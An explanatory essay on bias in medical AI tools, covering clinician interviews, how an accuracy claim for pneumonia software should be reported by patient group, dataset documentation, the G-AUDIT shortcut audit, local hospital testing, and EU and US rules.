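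Work on data often gets less attention than building models. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States for a 2021 paper whose title quotes one complaint, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced what the paper calls a data cascade, in which an early problem with data causes more problems later. The practitioners worked in areas such as health and conservation, where mistakes can do serious harm, so the figure may not apply to all AI projects. The interviews suggest that practitioners neglect data because of their incentives as well as gaps in their knowledge.

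### Problems that hospital staff notice

Staff who use AI tools talk more about particular groups of patients. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 clinicians, developers and administrators in one NHS trust in the West Midlands of England. A biomedical scientist told them, "We discovered the AI under-reading certain cell abnormalities in minority populations", so staff had to double-check everything. A radiology specialist said that a tool caught typical tumours but missed rare ones, probably because its training data included too few of them. Staff also reported that a voice system for sorting patients by urgency flagged people with strong regional accents too rarely.

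Sixteen participants mentioned misleading recommendations for minority groups, and 14 mentioned checking the output by hand for certain patients. Nouis and colleagues give percentages for these answers that imply a total of 24 people, not 40, so it is unclear what share of the staff gave them. They also report no error rates for the tools. The scientist's report is a good reason to test the blood cell software on patients from different groups, but it does not show how large the problem was.

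A developer in the trust described a system that had favoured elderly patients until the team retrained it on balanced data, and warned that bias "can creep back if we don't keep updating the dataset". An administrator said that the trust logs every recommendation and whether staff follow it. Such a log can show where staff and software disagree, but a further check is needed to establish who was right, and the log won't reveal cases where both made the same mistake.

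Of the 40 participants, 28 thought clinicians should bear the main responsibility for what happens to patients, but 23 thought developers or the institution should share it. Doctors were uneasy about being held responsible for advice they could not explain. One asked how much of the blame would fall on the developers if the AI was wrong but the doctor had signed the orders.

Doctors also know why the records are incomplete, because they write them. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which one doctor said that a busy physician may not ask about every symptom, especially those unrelated to movement. Another said that doctors don't have time to complete the full standard rating scale at each visit. A third called the pull test, in which the doctor tugs a patient backwards to check balance,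 "so variable".

A developer who saw only the finished dataset could easily misread its gaps. Suppose half of all patients sleep badly, but doctors ask about sleep at only 60% of visits. If the developer treats a blank as "no problem", they will conclude that only 30% sleep badly. If doctors ask men more often than women, the developer will also find a difference between the sexes that does not exist.

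### Relying on another profession's judgement

In these studies, people often noticed the weaknesses in their own field but took another profession's work on trust. One developer whom Aquino and colleagues interviewed thought organs were probably similar across races, but added, "you'd have to ask the doctor". The doctor who talked about rib fractures was certain there was no bias. Lars's field has long treated what the doctor says as the truth, while the radiologists at the American hospital began by trusting labels because other radiologists had made them. These people worked on different systems, but within a single project, each side could also assume that the other had checked.

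Clinicians notice when a tool fails a patient in front of them or ignores something they would have considered. They are less likely to notice when it wrongly classifies a patient as healthy and that patient never comes back. Developers notice missing labels and a narrow choice of hospitals, but can come to accept them as normal. Regulatory experts were quick to connect bias with discrimination and human rights, and none of those in the Australian study denied it. Hospital managers, who have to keep patients from waiting too long, gave more weight to speed.

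In the Parkinson's workshops, a technical expert said that an American healthcare algorithm had chosen patients for extra care "based on race". The expert probably meant the well-known cost-based algorithm, which did not use race at all. If so, the expert got the mechanism wrong, and someone who remembers the case this way might conclude that removing race as an input would have fixed the algorithm.

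Runquist wants the leaders of American health systems to take charge of the problem, since they decide which tools to buy and can demand information from vendors. Runquist assigns specific decisions to specific leaders, which could stop each profession from leaving the job to another. The article is one author's opinion and includes no test of whether hospitals that follow the advice have less biased tools.

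Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the cost-based algorithm, warned in 2023 in Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?* that without great care over the lessons drawn from old records, "we're going to teach algorithms bad lessons, too". In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, his written testimony to a US House committee, Obermeyer (2025) was hopeful that AI could both cut costs and improve care, which he called "a rare combination". The two positions are consistent, since he had shown in 2019 that a different label could make the same kind of tool much fairer. He discussed bias again in a June 2026 interview with KFF, a health policy organisation.

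Uché Blackstock, an emergency physician who founded the organisation Advancing Health Equity, is more concerned with who makes the decisions. In an October interview for KFF's *AI in Health Care* (2026), she argues that the communities a tool is meant to serve should help govern it, along with regulators and review boards. In *AI Is a Health Equity Issue for Us* (2026), Black Women's Health Imperative likewise objects that the benefits and risks of health AI are unevenly shared, and asks whom the present safeguards protect.

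Patients have had little say in most of this research. The Australian study included three patients' representatives among its 72 participants, and the English study included no patients. Patients could point out things that professionals overlook, such as a missing option on a questionnaire or the reason someone stopped coming to the clinic. But they would also need to know how a hospital had tested its tools. One of the 11 patients in the Parkinson's workshops expected AI to make diagnosis fairer because "it's an algorithm, so it works equally for everybody".

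## What an accuracy claim has to state

Suppose a company tells a hospital that its software is "94% accurate at detecting pneumonia" on chest X-rays. Nobody outside the company could check this, because the claim leaves out the patients, the source of the answers and the way the company counted. The hospital has to ask for those details one at a time. (The company and all its numbers are invented.)

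### Rewriting the claim

An accuracy claim has to state which patients the software was tested on. For example, a company might say that it tested version 3 of its software on 2,000 adults who had chest X-rays in the emergency departments of two city hospitals during 2024, and that neither hospital supplied training data. A children's hospital could then see that the accuracy figure may not apply to its patients. The claim also has to state the version, because versions can perform very differently, as Epic's two sepsis models did.

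The answers came from two radiologists who saw only the images, and the company kept only the cases on which they agreed. So the 94% measures agreement with radiologists. The FDA would want a company to describe it that way if the radiologists' opinion is not a reference standard. Within a day, 300 of the patients also had a CT scan, which shows the lungs in more detail. The software's answers matched the CT results for 255 of them, or 85%.

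Doctors tend to order CT scans for difficult cases, so part of that drop could come from the cases being harder. The company can find out by scoring the software's answers for the same 300 patients against the radiologists' answers. If the software gets 264 right, or 88%, six of the nine lost points come from harder cases and three from the change of reference.

The company also has to state which measure it used. The radiologists found pneumonia in 200 of the 2,000 patients. The software flagged 150 of these and 70 of the other 1,800, so its sensitivity is 75% and its specificity 96%. A program that never reported pneumonia would be 90% accurate on these patients. The company has to state the software's threshold too, because a different one could change which groups the software serves worst. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology how to identify and prevent inadvertent bias* reports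 that a group of radiology experts wants vendors to publish their thresholds.

Results by group need a range as well as a percentage. A common choice is the Wilson interval. If the software finds a share *p* of *n* patients, the 95% range is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Patients with pneumonia | Found by the software | Sensitivity | 95% range |
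|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 88 of 110 | 80% | 72–86% |
| Women | 62 of 90 | 69% | 59–78% |
| Over 85, both sexes | 7 of 12 | 58% | 32–81% |

The 11-point gap between men and women could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a real gap of more than 20 points. The row for people over 85 gives almost no information, but printing it is better than leaving readers to assume that the software works for that age group.

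Finally, the hospital asks about missing cases. The company began with 2,150 patients but left out 100 because the radiologists disagreed and 50 because the software could not read the image. Those 50 can't count as correct, since the software gave those patients no useful result. If the software was wrong about all 100 disputed cases, its accuracy is 1,880 / 2,150 = 87%. If it was right about all of them, its accuracy is 1,980 / 2,150 = 92%, which is still below the advertised 94%.

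The claim now reads:

> We tested version 3 on 2,150 adults who had chest X-rays in the emergency departments of two hospitals in 2024. Neither hospital supplied training data. Two radiologists, who saw only the images, agreed about 2,050 patients, and the software could read the images of 2,000 of them. At a threshold of 0.4, it flagged 150 of 200 patients with pneumonia (75%, range 69–80%) and 70 of 1,800 without it. It found 80% of cases in men (72–86%), 69% in women (59–78%) and 7 of 12 in people over 85. In the 300 patients who had CT, its result matched the CT finding 85% of the time.

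This is poor advertising, but another hospital could repeat the test and find out whether the numbers hold.

### What studies of commercial products report

Published studies seldom give this much detail. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products on outside patients. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race, but 77 (14% of the 545) also gave the software's performance for those groups.

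| | Studies that gave patient numbers by group | Of those, studies that also gave performance |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 | 59 |
| Age | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |

The first row leaves out 92 studies of one sex, such as those of prostate scans. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group, and manufacturer funding or author ties to the manufacturer made no clear difference. One researcher did the searching and sorting, so the review may have missed some studies, but such errors are unlikely to explain a figure as low as 14%.

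The records that companies publish with approved products can contain even less detail. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers Japan, found no product with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Records for three products did show differences between makes of scanner. One of these products detected 65% of lung nodules on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

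Walston and colleagues use a short formula to show how little an overall figure guarantees. In the worst case, every error falls on one group, so

lowest possible score for a group = 1 − (1 − overall score) / the group's share of the cases.

If overall accuracy is 94%, accuracy could be as low as 88% for a group that makes up half the patients, and 70% for one that makes up a fifth. The software could be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 6%. For Lunit Insight CXR, a real product, Walston and colleagues calculated that an average sensitivity of 84% would allow a sensitivity of only 66% for women, who were 47% of the patients. Strictly, the calculation should use women's share of the ill patients, which may differ. These are mathematical worst cases, and the real gaps are probably much smaller, but readers can't know how much smaller unless someone reports them.

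Reporting the results does not help much if the groups are too small. Walston and colleagues estimated that a study of tuberculosis software needs at least 139 men and 139 women with the disease to measure a sensitivity near 90% to within about five percentage points. If a tenth of patients have tuberculosis, the study needs about 1,400 men and 1,400 women in total. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined, 14 were probably too small.

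### Datasheets, model cards and checklists

Several kinds of standard document record the details in the rewritten claim. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. In it, the dataset's creators state why they made the dataset, whom it covers, how they collected and labelled the cases, and what they removed. A datasheet for the medical register that Johan used in his ultrasound research could have shown him whether a blank meant "nothing found" or "nobody wrote it down".

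Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards in 2019. A model card is a short summary of a trained model's intended use, its test data and its results for different groups.

In medicine, TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers on models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. It covers the patients, the outcome and how the researchers established it, missing data and fairness. Under the STANDING Together recommendations (2025), people who make a health dataset should describe who is in it and who is missing, and people who use it should check how their system performs for the groups at risk of harm.

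There is little evidence yet that such documents make systems more accurate or fairer. Walston and colleagues found no clear improvement in reporting by group after years of calls for it, which suggests that calls alone are not enough. Their search ended in November 2024, only months after TRIPOD+AI appeared, so their result is not a fair test of it. The checklists also have gaps. *State of abdominal CT datasets* found no established checklist for rating public collections of scans as training material. It adapted several others into seven categories of bias and used the rating "not available" where the documentation was too thin to judge.

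In a framework described by Digital Health Insights, the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, supports mandatory datasheets and model cards, along with quarterly plain-language reports for patients.

Complete and honest documentation can still leave a problem undetected. For example, a model card for the cost-based care tool could have been correct in every detail, and someone would still have had to ask whether cost was the right label.

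### Auditing a dataset before training

A datasheet also contains only what its writer thought to mention. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have built G-AUDIT, a tool that searches a dataset for shortcuts nobody suspected. Shortcuts are features that let a model guess the label without recognising the disease. The hospital of origin was one in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues.

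In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins describes a dataset that combines skin images from a cancer clinic, where staff often lay a ruler next to the growth, with images from a general clinic that uses another camera. A model trained on this dataset can learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. It will then do badly on a patient's phone photograph, which has no ruler.

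Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, measure two things for every recorded attribute, such as the clinic, the camera or the patient's age. The first is utility, or how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known.

Suppose that 400 of 500 images from the cancer clinic show cancer, compared with 100 of 500 from the general clinic. Overall, half the images show cancer, so the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Within either clinic the split is 80 to 20, which leaves 0.72 bits. The clinic therefore has a utility of 0.28 bits.

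The other is detectability, or how well a computer can predict the attribute from the image. The researchers train a separate network to predict it, then test that network on new images. If the disease affects the image, they train on cancerous and harmless growths separately, so that the network can't predict the clinic just by detecting cancer. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both measures, because a model can't use an attribute it can't detect.

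They tried this on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images. The scores below are adjusted for chance and the number of categories, so they are not in bits.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

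The size of an image can indicate which camera or clinic it came from, but has nothing to do with cancer. The network could still detect the original size after the researchers cropped and resized every image to the same dimensions.

Drenkow and colleagues tested how much harm a utility as small as 0.05 could do. They added to the images an artificial mark about as informative as the real attributes, trained a model, and then tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. The AUC fell by about 0.2. Conditions in real hospitals will rarely be this bad, so the drop is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

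Models had to check 5,201 passages from medical records for stigmatising language. In two of three tasks, the doctor's specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. In the records of 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a temperature that nobody had entered.

The zero for skin colour means that skin colour doesn't help predict which growths in this collection are labelled "malignant". It doesn't show that a model trained on the collection will work equally well on dark skin, and the Stanford test of skin algorithms gives good reason to doubt that it will. G-AUDIT also relies on the labels being correct and can test only attributes that someone recorded, so it can't examine the rulers directly if nobody noted them. Nor can it distinguish a shortcut from a useful clue. Age has a high enough utility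 to look suspicious, but older people do get more skin cancer, so a doctor has to interpret the results.

There is good evidence that the method finds flaws when they exist. *Data AUDIT* (2023) tested an earlier version by planting nearly invisible marks in images and checking the method's warnings against hundreds of trained models. These experiments did not address whether hospitals get fairer software from audited datasets.

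### Testing at the hospital that will use the system

A hospital can test how the pneumonia software performs on its own patients by having it score each new X-ray for a few months without showing doctors the scores. Staff then compare the scores with reference answers from a source they chose beforehand, and include some patients whom nobody suspected of having pneumonia. They can set a threshold using data from the earlier months and test it on data from the later ones. Local testing is worthwhile because the right threshold can vary widely between hospitals, as it did for Epic's sepsis model.

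A small hospital can take years to collect enough cases from a small group of patients. If it takes 20 chest X-rays a day, or 7,300 a year, and finds pneumonia in a tenth of them, a group that makes up 5% of its patients will have about 36 cases a year. Reaching the 139 cases that Walston and colleagues suggest would take nearly four years, and the company would probably have replaced the software by then.

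Ten similar hospitals could pool their results and have enough in about five months, and Walston and colleagues suggest shared testing laboratories for hospitals that can't do the work alone. But an average over ten hospitals can hide one where the software fails. It might be sensible to pool the results for small patient groups and have each hospital check its own overall figures.

Many hospitals also lack data on their patients' race, and patients may decline to provide it. Walston and colleagues recommend a second test on a benchmark dataset that includes race and is large enough to compare groups. A large gap between groups on the benchmark would be a warning even if the hospital could not check for one in its own records. Agreement between the two tests would be reassuring, but less so if the company had trained its software on the benchmark, which is a real possibility with public datasets.

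### European rules

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and hiring software. Training and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and suited to the place and setting where people will use the system. As far as possible, the data must also be free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must state what they assume the data measure, which should at least make them think about proxy labels. They must also look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 15 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

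None of these rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late. Companies will look to those standards for a number that defines "sufficiently representative", because the Act doesn't give one. Systems already on sale by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can also waive particular duties where the law for a product already gives equivalent protection.

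To compare error rates by race, a developer needs to know patients' race, which European privacy law protects as sensitive data. The EU AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a, now in effect, extends this permission to hospitals and other users of those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the extension does not require anyone to look for bias.

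Developers may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once the bias has been corrected. The EU's data protection authorities had asked for tight limits in January, according to National Law Review.

The limits protect patients, because a list of people's ethnicity or sexuality could do great harm if misused. But they also make some checks harder. If a company can't share the data, an independent tester will struggle to verify its figures by group. Bias can also return after an update, as the developer in the English hospital trust warned, and by then the company may have deleted the data needed to detect it.

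### American rules

In the United States, software that reads X-rays is a medical device and needs the FDA's permission. For most such products, the company gets it by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* notes that this does not show that the product improves patients' health. Walston and colleagues add that clearance does not establish that a product is unbiased for particular groups, and that companies do not have to publish the evidence they submit.

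2 Minute Medicine's *FDA cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* reports that of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Companies may have tested the others, since they can measure accuracy on old images without a trial. Without outcome data, a hospital usually has only the accuracy figure to go on, so the details behind that figure matter more.

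Other software, such as a risk score built into patient records, may not count as a device. A separate federal rule that took effect in 2025 required developers of certified record systems to give users something similar to a model card for predictive tools, with details of the training data and of tests for validity and fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping that requirement. The FDA also relaxed its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy could make some companies warier of correcting bias.

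Since May 2025, a federal anti-discrimination rule published a year earlier has required care providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination resulting from the tools they use. This is hard without information from the developer. *Addressing AI Algorithmic Bias in Health Care* (2024) recommends sharing the work between care providers, developers and regulators. If developers face fewer requirements, hospitals will have to do more of it, and small hospitals are the least able to.

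Hospitals can still use their power as customers. Runquist offers hospital leaders a pre-purchase checklist, sample contract clauses, and a reduced version of the programme for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. A clause requiring the vendor to supply results by group seems especially useful for these hospitals, because the vendor can run the test once and spread the cost over all its customers. The hospital then needs only enough staff to read the results and check, on a few hundred of its own patients, that the overall figures are roughly right.
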